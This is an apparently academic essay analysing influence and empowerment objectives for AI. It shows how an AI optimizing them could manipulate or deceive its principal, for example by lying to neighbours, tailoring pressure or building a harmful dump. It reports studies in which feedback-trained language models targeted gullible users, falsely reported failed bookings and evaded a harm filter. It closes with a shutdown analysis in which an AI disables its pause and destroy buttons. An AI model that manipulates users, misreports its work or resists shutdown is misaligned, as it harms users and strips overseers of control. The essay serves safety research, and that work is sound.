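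The designers could have the AI predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the swords had not changed. This works if the two opponents teach the player the same things about the game, because the AI no longer gains by choosing the flashy sword. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, which still counts towards the prediction. If the lessons that lead players to spend more usually also distort their ranking, an AI that chooses opponents for the lessons will distort the rankings about as reliably as if it were trying to. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that when the protected variable carries information about the score, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable.

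The researchers who had proposed the test for control incentives agreed. They replied that the absence of an incentive means only that influence is not one of the agent's subgoals, not that the agent has no influence, and they added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. This is a fair defence of the definition, but the agent may still change the principal's values, and the principal is not much better off just because the change was not a subgoal.

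Farquhar and colleagues respond that removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. One example is enough to show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that it is stable.

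Their own experiment is such an example. It simulated a population of recommenders serving ten types of user. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and every ten steps copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy in the recommendations. Users' loyalty to the service, which the researchers had not marked as delicate, grew at about the usual rate. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommender picked topics at random. The short-term recommender in the table from Carroll and colleagues is similar. It had no reason to plan ahead, but by users' initial standards its items were worth only 1.99, compared with 6.21 for the penalized recommender.

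Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. They also consider the possibility that the content a user finds most interesting is what would radicalize them. Someone who gets most of their information and advice from one AI is exposed to fewer opposing pressures, so the assumption that preferences are stable seems weakest for the principals who use their AI most.

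Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can also do harm. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate the first showing, valuing it at −100 points, but it would make him a believer who values each later one at +100. If the AI is scored by Bob's preferences at each moment, making him a believer gives it a positive total by the third step. If it is scored by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI arrives, the same rule has it show him conspiracy theories forever, which keeps him a believer even though his later preferences don't affect the score.

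The two designs fail in different ways, so a designer might combine them. In the palace kitchen, multiplying the path-specific gain by the similarity leaves the score for training the servants at 8.3 and reduces the score for training combined with scrambling to about 3.3, which correctly breaks the tie in favor of training alone. Harms's formula combines the two designs in this way, with its fixed $Q$ and its similarity. The AI can still gain from changing the principal's values if the change brings enough power, and it still has a reason to avoid the history of philosophy.

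There may be no formula that avoids this trade-off. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each objective either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI's best option in many situations was to do nothing. All eight score an AI by how well it satisfies preferences, so the result does not directly cover influence objectives. But Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics fits a different story about Bob, in which the influence can seem welcome. If so, a formula that contains only probabilities and scores cannot always separate manipulation from help. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having settled what separates the two.

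## Does the reward for changing the principal remain?

An influence objective needs a penalty or a path-specific score only if its measure of influence rewards changing the principal. The measures differ a good deal on this. Suppose someone chooses tea or coffee every morning, wants tea 95% of the time, and always gets what they choose. An AI could leave them as they are, make them undecided, or pressure them so hard that they choose tea even when they would rather have coffee. For value-based power, let *Q* give equal weight to loving tea and loving coffee, with the loved drink worth 100 and the other −100.

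| Measure | Prefers tea | Undecided | Always pressed into tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal-based power (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value-based power (points) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Only effective empowerment directly rewards the AI for unsettling the preference. The equal numbers in the other rows mean only that the AI gains nothing from the change itself, so they are less reassuring than they look.

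### Reshaping values at no cost

As the hypnotist example showed, a fixed *Q* lets the AI reshape Alice's values without penalty whenever this raises her power in another way. There are more ways to do this once she makes more than one decision, because what people want today affects what they can do tomorrow.

Harms's version for several points in time calculates power separately at each one and averages the results. The values in each calculation are hypothetical, but the situation in which Alice finds herself on Tuesday depends on what the real Alice did on Monday. Suppose that on Monday she can spend the kitchen's budget on a feast, which leaves two foods to choose from on Tuesday, or save it, which leaves three. If she makes no slips, her power over Tuesday's dinner is about 33 with two foods and 50 with three. If she is 80% likely to want the feast, her expected power on Tuesday is

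$$0.8\times33.3+0.2\times50\approx36.7$$

An AI that turned her into a miser, with only a 10% chance of wanting the feast, would raise this to about 48.3. Her power over Monday's decision would stay the same, since the formula averages over misers and gluttons either way, so the AI would gain almost 12 points by changing what she wants.

It could do even better by topping up the budget, which would give her 50 points on Tuesday without changing her values. Whether it does that or makes her a miser depends only on which is easier.

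### Steering choices and leaving values alone

A reader of Harms's proposal worried about a different kind of manipulation. Some orders are easier to fill than others, so the AI might leave Alice's values unchanged but pressure her to order whatever the kitchen makes best. If that is pizza, everyone would order pizza and get it.

Harms replied that Alice's power would then be zero, no matter how reliably the kitchen produced pizza, because the same order appears in both halves of the formula and cancels out.

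If the AI forces only a fraction $q$ of her orders, without regard to her values, her power shrinks in proportion:

$$\text{Power}_q=(1-q)\,\text{Power}_0$$

With perfect servants and her usual slips, forcing a quarter of her orders lowers her power from about 43 to about 32.

The formula also treats advice differently from pressure, which seems right. Suppose Alice makes no slips, but the kitchen has run out of broccoli and sends cake to anyone who orders broccoli. Her power is then 25. If the AI warns her, she will order her second choice when she likes broccoli best, and her power rises to about 33. The warning changes some of her orders, as pressure would, but the new orders still follow from what she wants.

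This answers the objection well as the reader put it, but it covers only one decision at a time. An AI can give up Alice's power over one decision to increase her power over many others. If it presses her into saving on Monday, she has three foods for certain, which adds about 13 points at each later dinner that depends on the savings. Even if the pressure reduces her power on Monday by 100 points, the AI more than makes up the loss after eight dinners.

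The calculation with $q$ also assumes that the pressure affects people equally, whatever their values. Real manipulators usually tailor their approach. Suppose the AI can infer Alice's values from her behaviour, and uses pressure that works only on someone with exactly those values. If $Q$ gives those values a weight of $\epsilon$, her forced orders can change each half of the comparison by at most $200\epsilon$, since values run from −100 to 100. Her measured power therefore falls by at most $400\epsilon$. For a weight of one in a million, that is 0.0004 points, even though the real Alice no longer has any say. A fixed $Q$ therefore protects the principal much better from crude pressure than from pressure designed for them.

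### Unsettling a firm preference

A more basic problem with effective empowerment is that it falls as people's choices become easier to predict. The tea drinker scores about 0.29 bits, as does the person who wants the lamp on nineteen evenings out of twenty. An undecided person scores one bit, about 3.5 times as much. The AI can gain more when there are more options. Someone who picks their favourite of eight drinks 95% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, scores about 0.43 bits. If the AI makes them equally likely to pick any of the eight, they score 3 bits, about seven times as much.

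Unsettling a preference can also raise the score more than helping does. Suppose the machine serves the wrong drink one time in ten, which lowers the tea drinker's score to about 0.12 bits. Repairing the machine would restore the score to 0.29. Leaving the machine broken and making the person undecided would raise the score to 0.53, a gain more than twice as large.

The pizza objection, which fails against value-based power, works here in a slightly different form. The AI could leave the tea drinker's preference alone and pressure them into drinking coffee on a random 47% of mornings. They would then drink each about half the time and score a full bit, as long as the AI's description of the current state doesn't reveal which mornings it has picked. The formula measures whether the person's action determined the drink, but not whether the action reflected what they wanted. The same pressure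 would reduce their value-based power to 53% of its former level.

That description of the current state also matters because effective empowerment measures only the information the action adds to it. If the description includes everything the person wants that morning, their choice is already certain, and they score zero however well the machine works. An AI that knows its principal very well could therefore conclude that the principal has hardly any influence, as it would if it calculated Alice's power from its own beliefs about her.

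Yang and colleagues use a random-movement estimate, which happens to remove the reward for unsettling people because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A more accurate estimate, based on people's real choices, would restore that reward.

Channel capacity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often the person actually chooses tea. But for the same reason, the AI's reward doesn't fall if it pressures them into choosing tea, or if it persuades someone never to use an off button.

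### Making people more effective, and misleading them

An AI that maximizes goal-based power can gain by changing how well people pursue their goals, though not just by persuading someone to want tea instead of coffee. In Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour, people's actions can depend on what they have seen the AI do and on the state of the world, which the AI's earlier actions have shaped. The AI can therefore raise its score by moving people into states where, according to the model, they pursue their goals more effectively.

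One version of their model makes this explicit. A person who faces $k$ options, each of which attains a different goal, picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how rationally they choose. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary from state to state, and note that the AI would then have an incentive to choose states in which it is higher.

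That incentive can be strong. With $\zeta=2$, a person has the most power when given about $e^{\beta}-1$ options. For $\beta=2$, this is six options, which give about 1.09 bits, compared with 0.63 bits for two options. If the AI could change the person by raising $\beta$ to 3, the best number would be 19 options, which give about 2.40 bits. Going from two options to six therefore adds less than half a bit, and changing the person as well adds another 1.3 bits.

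Raising $\beta$ would often be welcome. An AI could do it by letting people sleep, teaching them to compare options, or turning off their notifications. It might also give them stimulants or keep away friends who distract them. In both cases the person becomes better at pursuing whatever goal they have, and goal-based power has no term for whether they agreed to the change or would still recognize themselves afterwards.

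The model also includes people's beliefs about one another, and here Heitzig and Potham concede that the AI might choose to deceive. They expect this where accurate beliefs would make it harder for people to achieve their goals. Their examples are coordination problems and dilemmas in which the best arrangement for everyone is far from any that self-interested people would keep to.

Suppose two neighbours share an unmarked boundary. Each would move the fence if they thought the other would put up with it, and both would in fact put up with it. If they know this about each other, the fence keeps moving, and each can count on only two of the four things they might want to do with their garden. If the AI convinces each of them that the other would go to court, the fence stays where it is and each can do all four. Their individual power rises from one bit to two. With $\xi=1$, their combined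 power rises from

$$-\log_2\left(2^{-1}+2^{-1}\right)=0\qquad\text{to}\qquad-\log_2\left(2^{-2}+2^{-2}\right)=1$$

The AI has gained one bit by lying to both of them. Neither is likely to find out, because the false belief stops them from testing it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting from the AI's reward a measure of how far people's beliefs about one another differ from the AI's model of how they behave. The AI would then lose reward by telling the lie about the fence, and would have a reason to share what it knows. But the penalty would not cover lies about anything other than how people behave, and, as with Harms's penalty for preference shifts, a large enough gain in power can outweigh it. It also depends on the AI's model being right, because if the model is wrong, the AI gains by talking people out of accurate beliefs.

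### Evidence from systems rewarded for approval

An AI might have a reason to change people but never learn how. The empowerment experiments couldn't test this because they held people's goals fixed. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on users' reactions. Researchers rewarded these models for approval rather than influence, so the results can't be used to determine which measure of influence is safest. They do show whether a model can learn through training to get reward by manipulating the user.

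The reward for changing the principal can remain. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found this in simulated conversations. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

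In one scenario, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Much like pressing everyone into ordering pizza, this increases the reward when the reward is approval, but value-based power would fall if people took up smoking regardless of what they cared about. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario is unrealistic.

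In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

The model also learned whom to manipulate. In therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues made most users independent-minded and a few gullible. The gullible users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. An AI that maximizes value-based power would also do best by tailoring its pressure to each person, and it would probably be just as hard to catch.

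Later experiments suggest that whether this happens depends on the model and the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models in three adapted versions of these scenarios, with half the users easy to exploit. In the therapy scenario, larger models exploited those users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In the scenarios about risky choices and political questions, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72). In these two scenarios, the model had to infer from a message's style which users would reward bad advice.

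In these experiments, a model could also earn high ratings harmlessly, through a better tone or more personal advice. Eshuijs and colleagues add that their models learned by comparing a handful of their own replies to the same message, so replies that safety training had made very rare would seldom appear and be reinforced. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a pool of 160, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance to be reinforced. An incentive to manipulate may therefore have little effect on a system that hardly ever tries it. But the largest model in the later study had only 14 billion parameters, and a more capable system might work out the strategy without first trying it by chance.

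Targeting also requires information about the user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was at fault. The original model told about 34% of the writers at fault that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted that reassurance.

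During this training, the model was not shown what each user wanted. It still distinguished writers who were at fault from those who weren't, but became more likely to side with both. Asking the model to tell them when they were wrong made little difference for writers at fault. The share it sided with rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to side with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

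This matters for influence objectives because measuring either goal-based or value-based power requires a detailed model of how the principal would behave. A model accurate enough to measure someone's power could probably also be used to find the pressure that works on them.

All three studies relied on simulated users, which may exaggerate the problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found the simulated ones more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the AI, and less varied. But fine-tuning on preferences also made the models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and real people then rewarded both traits again in their judgements.

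In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta predicted which replies real users would give a heart emoji and used those predictions as part of a model's reward. In live tests, the version rewarded most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it did worse on the researchers' measures of helpfulness and safety. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and models trained too hard for hearts began to add repetitive, affectionate goodbyes. This is evidence that a system will exploit a measure of approval in the real world, but the experiment didn't measure whether the system changed what its users wanted.

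Rewarding an AI for real users' approval may even reward it for reducing their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. People may judge their long-term interests poorly in the moment, or they may want to hand over some decisions. Either way, the finding gives some support to influence objectives, because a good measure of influence would not reward an AI for taking decisions away from people just because they liked it.

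Adding a safeguard to a reward can also change the form manipulation takes. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to recognize as harmful.

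## Does it count as influence when outcomes hinge on arbitrary choices?

Suppose Alice has a touch panel for her lamp. Touching the left half turns the lamp on and touching the right half turns it off, so the panel gives her one bit of channel capacity. An AI that maximizes channel capacity replaces it with a panel that distinguishes 1,024 finger positions, 512 on each half. The lamp works as before, but each position also makes a fan blow the dust on top of the wardrobe into a different arrangement. Alice can now bring about 1,024 distinguishable states, so her channel capacity is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

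Nine of those bits are inflated influence. Alice can't see the top of the wardrobe and wouldn't care about the dust if she could.

Effective empowerment also rises, even though it counts only what she actually does. If her finger is equally likely to land anywhere on the half she is aiming for, the dust adds nine bits. For someone who wants the lamp on nineteen evenings out of twenty, effective empowerment rises from 0.29 bits to 9.29, and almost all of that comes from the unsteadiness of their hand.

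This can do harm when the AI has limited time and materials, because it may install the panel instead of mending the stairs, which might add only a bit or two of influence. It could also make the finger positions control things that matter, such as the heating or the locks. As with the unlabelled buttons, it would have no reason to tell Alice which position did what.

### How defenders of empowerment can answer

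A reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an extreme case in which the AI forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have as much control as anyone could, but would almost certainly produce a universe they hated.

Cannell suggests counting only the states that a person could reach with limited computing power. This solves the box example, since nobody could work out which action leads to a good universe, but not the dust example. The AI could print a chart of the dust arrangements and make the panel guide Alice's finger to the one she picks, so she could produce any of the 1,024 at will.

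Cannell has also argued that empowerment and people's values diverge only when the AI plans over too short a period. A longer period doesn't obviously help here, because if every touch leaves its own trace in the dust, a hundred touches add 900 bits of empowerment.

Another defence is to assume that people might want anything. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof treats each person's reward function as a random draw, with every way of weighting the states of the world equally likely. On that assumption, no choice is arbitrary, because some imaginary person cares about each arrangement of dust. But the bound is then on the average over these imaginary people, and hardly any of them care much about the lamp, because random weights on 1,024 states give nearly the same total to the 512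 with the lamp on as to the 512 with it off. The average can therefore be high while the real Alice sits in the dark.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the most precise form of the objection, using a switchboard with seven useless switches that resembles the dust panel. They show that a useless option can have arbitrarily large channel capacity, and that an AI that maximizes capacity will choose it over an option that lets the person reach every goal they might have.

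They also study a quantity that leaves the dust out. *Goal revelation* is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens:

$$I(G;\xi)=H(G)-H(G\mid\xi)$$

Here $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ (xi) is the sequence of states that follows. If Alice is equally likely to want the lamp on or off, goal revelation is one bit with either panel, because the exact position of her finger has nothing to do with what she wants. It is also one bit if the AI swaps the wires so that she always gets the opposite of what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation stays the same under any such swap, even one that makes every goal unattainable, so it can show that a choice reflects the person's goal but not whether the choice achieves it.

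### When every state counts as a goal

Goal-based power leaves out the dust only if the list of possible goals includes no arrangement of dust. Heitzig and Potham consider a version in which every state of the world is a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list. With 1,024 attainable goals, the new panel gives Alice about 10 bits in this version too.

In this version, they calculate power from the end of the story backwards:

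$$2^{W(s)}=1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s)^{\zeta}\,2^{W(s')}$$

The 1 is for the state the person is already in. Each $s'$ is a possible next state, and $\Pr(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of reaching it if the person tries to. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\zeta=2$, a single touch of the old panel gives Alice about 1.57 bits if she makes no mistakes, compared with 9.97 bits for the new one.

Value-based power can have the same problem, depending on the reference distribution $Q$. If $Q$ draws a random value for each of the 1,024 states, the new panel raises Alice's power from about 33 to almost 100, the maximum. But Harms wanted $Q$ to favour simple values, and "I want the lamp on" is much simpler than a ranking of 1,024 arrangements of dust. If nearly all the hypothetical people drawn from $Q$ care only about the lamp, her power stays at about 33.

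### How many options a person can use

These calculations assume that Alice can hit the exact spot she wants. Heitzig and Potham's model of human error makes very large menus unattractive. If each of $k$ options attains a different goal, and people choose with the limited rationality $\beta$ described earlier, their power is

$$W_k=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

The first term rises with the number of options. The second falls, because a longer menu gives the person more ways to go wrong. Setting the derivative to zero gives

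$$\frac{1}{k}=\frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k^*=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, this gives the 19 options mentioned earlier. The table compares that menu with shorter and longer ones.

| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |
| 1,024 | 2% | −1.40 |

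Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI that maximizes channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. Their AI would not install the 1,024-position panel, because that would take Alice from 0.86 bits to less than zero.

This is an advantage, but it limits inflation without preventing it. A panel with 19 arrangements of dust still scores well above one that controls the lamp. The highest-scoring menu is also an odd optimum, because she gets the wrong thing from it almost half the time. With $\zeta=3$, the highest-scoring menu has ten options, and she gets what she wants about 70% of the time.

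The AI can also get around the limit by splitting the menu. Suppose it gives Alice ten separate switches, each of which sends one speck of dust left or right, and she uses each as reliably as a menu of two. Power adds up across unrelated choices, so ten switches that score 0.86 bits each score 8.6 bits together, while the panel with the same number of outcomes scored −1.40.

Alternatively, the AI could raise $\beta$. If it printed the chart and guided Alice's finger, it would in effect make her choices about dust more rational. At $\beta\approx6.9$, the best menu has 1,024 options.

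### Choosing goals for their meaning

The more direct reply is to leave dust arrangements off the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive that list from what large language models have learned about what people generally want. This would require statistics about people in general but no data about a particular principal's goals. Few people have ever written that they want the dust on their wardrobe in a particular arrangement, so the AI would probably gain nothing from the panel.

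I think using a list of sensible goals is the right way to handle the dust example, but it gives up some of the appeal of influence. Heitzig and Potham wanted to rely as little as possible on what states of the world mean to anyone, and choosing which goals are sensible depends partly on that meaning.

The score also depends on how someone wrote the list of goals. Suppose the AI can give Alice control of either her front door or her music player, and whatever she doesn't control stays as it is. The list has two goals for the door, locked and unlocked, and thirty for the music, one for each song. If she controls the door, she can attain both door goals and the goal for the song already playing, so the sum is 3 and her power is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If she controls the music, she can attain all thirty song goals and the goal for the door's current state, so the sum is 31 and her power is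 log₂ 31, about 4.95 bits. The AI therefore gives her control of the music player. If the list had only "music on" and "music off" for the music, the two options would score the same.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the score can be distorted when the list divides some goals more finely than others or includes some that are much broader than others. A broad goal such as "the house is standing" usually holds whatever Alice does. If her list has a hundred such goals, a new goal that she can attain raises her power by only 0.014 bits, compared with a full bit if the list had only one such goal. Because the formula for groups protects people with little power, padding someone's list with such goals also makes them seem less in need of protection.

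They suggest making every state a goal to avoid these distortions, but then control over where dust settles also counts as influence. A designer can either judge which goals deserve separate entries or count every state the model distinguishes. The second option also involves judgement, because somebody decides how detailed the model is. If the model doesn't record dust, no measure can reward the AI for moving it around, but the AI also can't account for the dust giving somebody asthma.

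A person can inspect and dispute a list of goals. The greater danger is that the AI's training shapes the list. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" sets of goals could lead to the same wishful thinking as convenient models of human behaviour. A list of thousands of easy, slightly different goals would make everyone look powerful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion paper on how an AI that maximizes this kind of power can game the choice of goals.

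### Raising the stakes

An AI can also inflate measured influence without adding any outcomes, by making the existing ones differ more in value. This raises value-based power but not measures in bits, which treat all outcomes alike. Harms withdrew the value-based measure because of a flaw he found in how it responds to such changes.

Suppose Alice will decide whether an empty plot of land becomes a garden or a playground. There are two possible sets of values, equally likely under $Q$. The garden scores 1 and the playground 0 under one set, and the scores are reversed under the other. The AI could also turn the plot into a toxic dump, which scores −1 under both sets of values.

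Write $f(w,a)$ for what the AI brings about when the person's values are $w$ and their action is the one that someone with values $a$ would take. If actions reveal values perfectly, value-based power becomes

$$\text{Power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\big]$$

As before, the first half combines an action based on $v$ with a person who has values $v'$. The second half uses $v'$ for both the action and the person, and both halves use $v$ to score the result.

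One AI always obeys, while another obeys only when the action and the values don't match, and builds the dump when they match.

| The two sets of values drawn | Always obeys | Builds the dump when they match |
|---|---|---|
| The same (half the time) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Different (half the time) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

The second AI scores twice as much. When the two draws are the same, the halves of the formula cancel out, so the dump doesn't lower the AI's score. When the draws differ, only the subtracted half contains a match, and subtracting the disaster's negative value raises the score.

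In practice, people mostly act on the values they have. Alice wants a garden, but when she asks for one, the AI builds a dump. If she mistakenly asks for a playground, the AI builds it, so she doesn't get a garden either way.

The AI's score rises as the dump gets worse. If the dump scored −100 on both sets of values, the AI would score 50.5. Harms concluded that an AI maximizing his formula would try to make the universe as bad as possible according to as many plausible values as possible, and that becoming incorrigible would be an easy first step.

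He had expected the formula to produce obedience because the AI learns $v$ from the action in the first half, and so can serve it, but sees only $v'$ in the second half, and so can't aim at harming $v$ in particular. But the AI can harm $v$ without aiming at it, because a dump is bad by almost anyone's values.

The trick works only if the AI can infer what Alice values from something other than her action, such as her expression. Harms separated the person's values from their action to deal with servants who read body language, but this also lets the AI distinguish the calculation's hypothetical mismatches from real life. His penalty for changing the principal's values doesn't help either, because the AI can build the dump without changing what Alice wants.

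Goal-based power doesn't have this flaw. The calculation assumes that Alice wants the garden and acts accordingly. She still gets a dump, so her capability is zero. But because the measure doesn't separate what she wants from what she does, the camera-controlled lamp would get the maximum score, at least if the AI's model treats a facial expression as part of a person's behaviour.

### Two patches

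Harms considered two repairs. The simpler one drops the subtracted half:

$$\text{Power}'=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[v(f(v',v))\big]$$

The other keeps the subtraction but adds a third set of hypothetical values, $v^*$, so that the person's values and action are independent in both halves:

$$\text{Power}^*=\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v',v))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v^*,v'))\big]$$

Two more options for the plot show the drawback of each patch. One is a park with a few swings, worth 0.8 by either set of values. The other is a spoiled version of whatever Alice asks for, such as a garden ringed with broken glass. It is worth 0.5 by the values that favour her request and −1 by the other set.

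| What the AI does | What Alice gets | Original formula | Subtracted half dropped | Third set of values added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Builds the dump when action and values match | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always builds the park | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Builds a spoiled version of what she asks for | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Both patches rank obedience above the dump, and dropping the subtracted half puts all four policies in the order Alice would prefer. But the AI now gets credit for pleasing people without listening to them. If it understood Alice's request correctly only 70% of the time, obeying would score 0.7, and it would build the park whatever she said. The original formula would still favour obeying, by 0.2 to 0. Harms worried about a more serious case, in which the principal's instructions are ambiguous and most of the values the principal might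 hold would benefit from the AI having more power. The AI might then accumulate power until the ambiguity is resolved, though it would still have a reason to help the principal speak clearly.

Adding a third set of values makes Alice's expression useless to the AI, as Harms intended. Because the person's values and action are independent in both halves, the best response to each action is the same whatever her expression reveals. But the AI still maximizes how good the result is by the values behind the request minus how good it is by the average values in $Q$, so it prefers the garden with broken glass to an ordinary garden, because people who wanted a playground would hate the glass. Harms noticed a version of this in 2024, when he wrote that an AI could raise the score by making each possible person dislike what the others would choose, but he wasn't sure how much it mattered.

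Both patches also give little weight to the situation the AI will actually face. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely sets of values instead of two, each with its own favourite worth 1. The action then matches the values in only one draw in a thousand. With the subtracted half dropped, an AI that obeys in every other case and builds the dump in that one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for full obedience. A small error in its calculations could reverse that ranking. Harms made a related point about the second patch. If designers choose a policy using a model in which the AI's behaviour has no link to the person's values, but the link exists in reality, they can't know what the policy will do.

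Harms also thought that the second patch complicated the formula without capturing what power means, and he decided to keep the formalism only as a warning. He still considers corrigibility the most promising target for a powerful AI, but he now urges extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents what people value. An example with two sets of values and three outcomes is enough to show the flaw, but none of the researchers who read his 2024 work seem to have noticed it. Harms found it by accident in 2025 while working through a toy problem for someone else.

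## Is power that runs through the AI the principal's own?

A capable, obedient AI is likely to be the largest single source of its principal's measured power. Goal-based power, value-based power and effective empowerment all depend on what follows from the person's choices, and such an AI would bring about much of that. None of the formulas separates what people can do themselves from what they can do only by asking the AI. An AI that maximizes one of them is therefore rewarded for being useful, with no penalty if it becomes indispensable.

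### Serving and teaching

Suppose someone has moved to a country whose language they don't speak. An AI can interpret for them all day, or spend part of the day teaching them the language. The table gives the person's power in bits.

| What the AI does | While the AI works | If the AI stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets | 12 | 2 |
| Teaches | 10 | 8 |

With the interpreter, they can choose among about 4,000 outcomes, but among only four once it is gone. With the teacher, they can choose among about 1,000, and 256 of those would still be available without it.

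If the AI assumes that it will fail with probability $f$, and simply averages, interpreting and teaching score

$$12(1-f)+2f=12-10f\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10(1-f)+8f=10-2f$$

Teaching scores higher only if $f$ is above 25%, and few people would use an AI that unreliable. If the AI puts the chance of failure at 1%, interpreting scores 11.9 and teaching scores 9.98. At that rate, a bit of power that the person would keep without the AI counts about a hundredth as much as a bit that the working AI provides. The AI therefore has little incentive to keep the few words the person knows from fading through disuse, and none if its model of the world leaves out its own failure.

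Heitzig and Potham don't use simple averaging. Their formula gives most weight to the futures in which people have the least power. With its parameters set to 1, and only one future moment to consider, interpreting scores

$$-\log_2\big[(1-f)\,2^{-12}+f\,2^{-2}\big]$$

and the score for teaching has the same form. Teaching now wins once $f$ exceeds about 0.3%. At 1%, it scores about 10.0 bits and interpreting about 8.5.

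This is an advantage of their formula, but it also carries a risk. An AI that gives so much weight to a future without itself can prepare the person for that future, or it can prevent that future from happening.

### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which only the second response is available. A person has $y$ bits of power while the AI is active and $x$ bits while it is paused or destroyed. The AI decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button adds one bit, because the person can then choose whether to use it. The AI expects that at any step the person will have it paused with probability $p$ if the pause button works and will destroy it with probability $q$ if the destroy button works.

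With $y=100$, $x=90$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI leaves the pause button working if $p$ is below about 1/11. The button adds one bit all the time and removes ten bits for a fraction $p$ of the time, so it is a net gain if the person seldom uses it. Destruction removes ten bits forever, so by the paper's approximation the AI disables the destroy button unless $q$, the chance of the person pressing it at any step, is below roughly one in a thousand.

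The result assumes a single person and an AI that always takes the best-scoring option, although Heitzig and Potham recommend a softer rule. If the person would keep the AI paused nearly all the time, the AI disables both buttons, unless its help is worth less than one bit. Most importantly, the result assumes that $p$ and $q$ are fixed numbers, so the person never destroys the AI in response to harm it has started to do, which is the main reason for having the destroy button.

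The proof also contains a slip that makes the AI look more tolerant than it would be. The objective combines moments by adding up terms of the form $2^{-\xi\eta y}$, but the proof uses $y^{-\xi\eta}$. If one puts the objective's own term back in and sets $\xi\eta$ to 1, the AI permits pausing only when

$$p\,\gamma\,(2^{d}-1)<1$$

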